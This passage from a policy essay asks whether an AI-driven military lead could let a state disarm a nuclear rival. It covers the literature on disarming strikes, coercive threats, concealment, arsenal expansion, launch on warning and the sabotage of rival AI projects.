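Winter-Levy and Lalwani also point out that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. This is some evidence of restraint, though the early American arsenal was small and probably could not have ended a war quickly. Leaders may become more willing to strike if a strike would kill fewer people. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

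In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. Weisiger assumes that hiding nuclear weapons will remain easier than finding them. Aschenbrenner's case is that AI would make finding them easier than hiding them, so they disagree more about technology than about how leaders behave.

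Weisiger is more persuasive about what happens after the strike. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Even a country with a reliable nuclear monopoly might struggle to get its way in everyday disputes. By the rule of thumb used for Taiwan, occupying China would take about 28 million soldiers or police. An attacker could instead threaten to destroy cities, and a disarmed government might surrender within hours. But it could hand over only some things that quickly, such as a disputed island or its remaining weapons. Governing its people against their will would take as long as any other occupation.

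### A threat instead of a strike

A country with a large enough advantage might not have to attack. Pimpale suggests that it could show its rival that a nuclear war was unwinnable and demand concessions. This would avoid the risk of a strike, and perhaps nobody would die.

The threat has to be believable, though, and demonstrating the capabilities behind it may make them less effective. If the leading country reveals where a rival's submarine is, the crew can move or change its methods. Demonstrating a missile defence is easier, but it shows the rival what to overcome.

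*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower approach, in which the leading country makes a series of demands, none worth fighting a nuclear war over, that could eventually leave the rival powerless. The danger is that nobody knows beforehand which demand a frightened government will refuse. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about.

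According to the essay, even a large American lead would probably not be enough to disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has almost no AI industry, so in the essay's scenario it might lose its influence over a period of years as other economies outgrew it, without ever being attacked. The fastest victories seem most likely against smaller nuclear powers, which are the most exposed. An attacker that destroys each warhead with 99% probability has about a 60% chance of eliminating an arsenal of 50, compared with 5% for one of 300.

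### What rivals would do in the meantime

Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether one country can turn progress in AI into a military advantage faster than the others can adapt. Rivals would notice new satellites and missile defences, but they might miss software that helped the leading country make better use of intelligence it already had. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

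Hiding is the cheapest response. A country can hang nets over roads, build decoy trucks, play recordings of submarine noise underwater and drive its launchers faster. None of this requires advanced AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who argues that AI may help with deception as well, acting as a "fog of war machine". Aschenbrenner could answer that the side with better AI would also be better at seeing through tricks, but an attacker would have to see through nearly all of them to disarm the defender.

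Rivals can also build more weapons. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, and could have 1,000 by 2030. Scharre thinks China is expanding its arsenal partly in response to American advances in satellites and drones. An attacker that destroys 95% of the warheads would leave about ten from an arsenal of 200 and 50 from one of 1,000. It would have to destroy 99% of the larger arsenal to leave only ten. Pimpale warns that a country with much cheaper factories could eventually outspend a rival that builds more weapons, but this would take more time.

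Launching on warning is riskier, because a government that fires as soon as its sensors report an attack cannot lose its missiles in their silos but may start a nuclear war by mistake. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, received a call saying that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from telephoning the president when he learned from a second call that it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe the warning. Pimpale finds that Russia and China are both moving towards launching on warning.

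A government would be under even more pressure if it feared losing a fast war before it could respond. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect countries to take high-risk steps if AI threatens their ability to retaliate. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. Some nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of launches, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means and have no way to enforce it.

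A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, arguing that only its rivals would gain. That may be too pessimistic, because the leader would also benefit if its rivals stopped preparing to launch on warning.

Finally, a rival could attack before the build-up was complete. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries would sabotage an AI project that threatened to give another state overwhelming power, using cyberattacks or even missiles against its data centres. Sabotage has to come early, because it achieves much less once the leading country has trained its AI and stored copies elsewhere. But at that stage nobody can be sure that the lead will become decisive, so the rival would be risking war based on a forecast. If war followed,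 neither side could yet disarm the other. They would fight with the missiles, ships and interceptors they already had, and both would still have their nuclear weapons.
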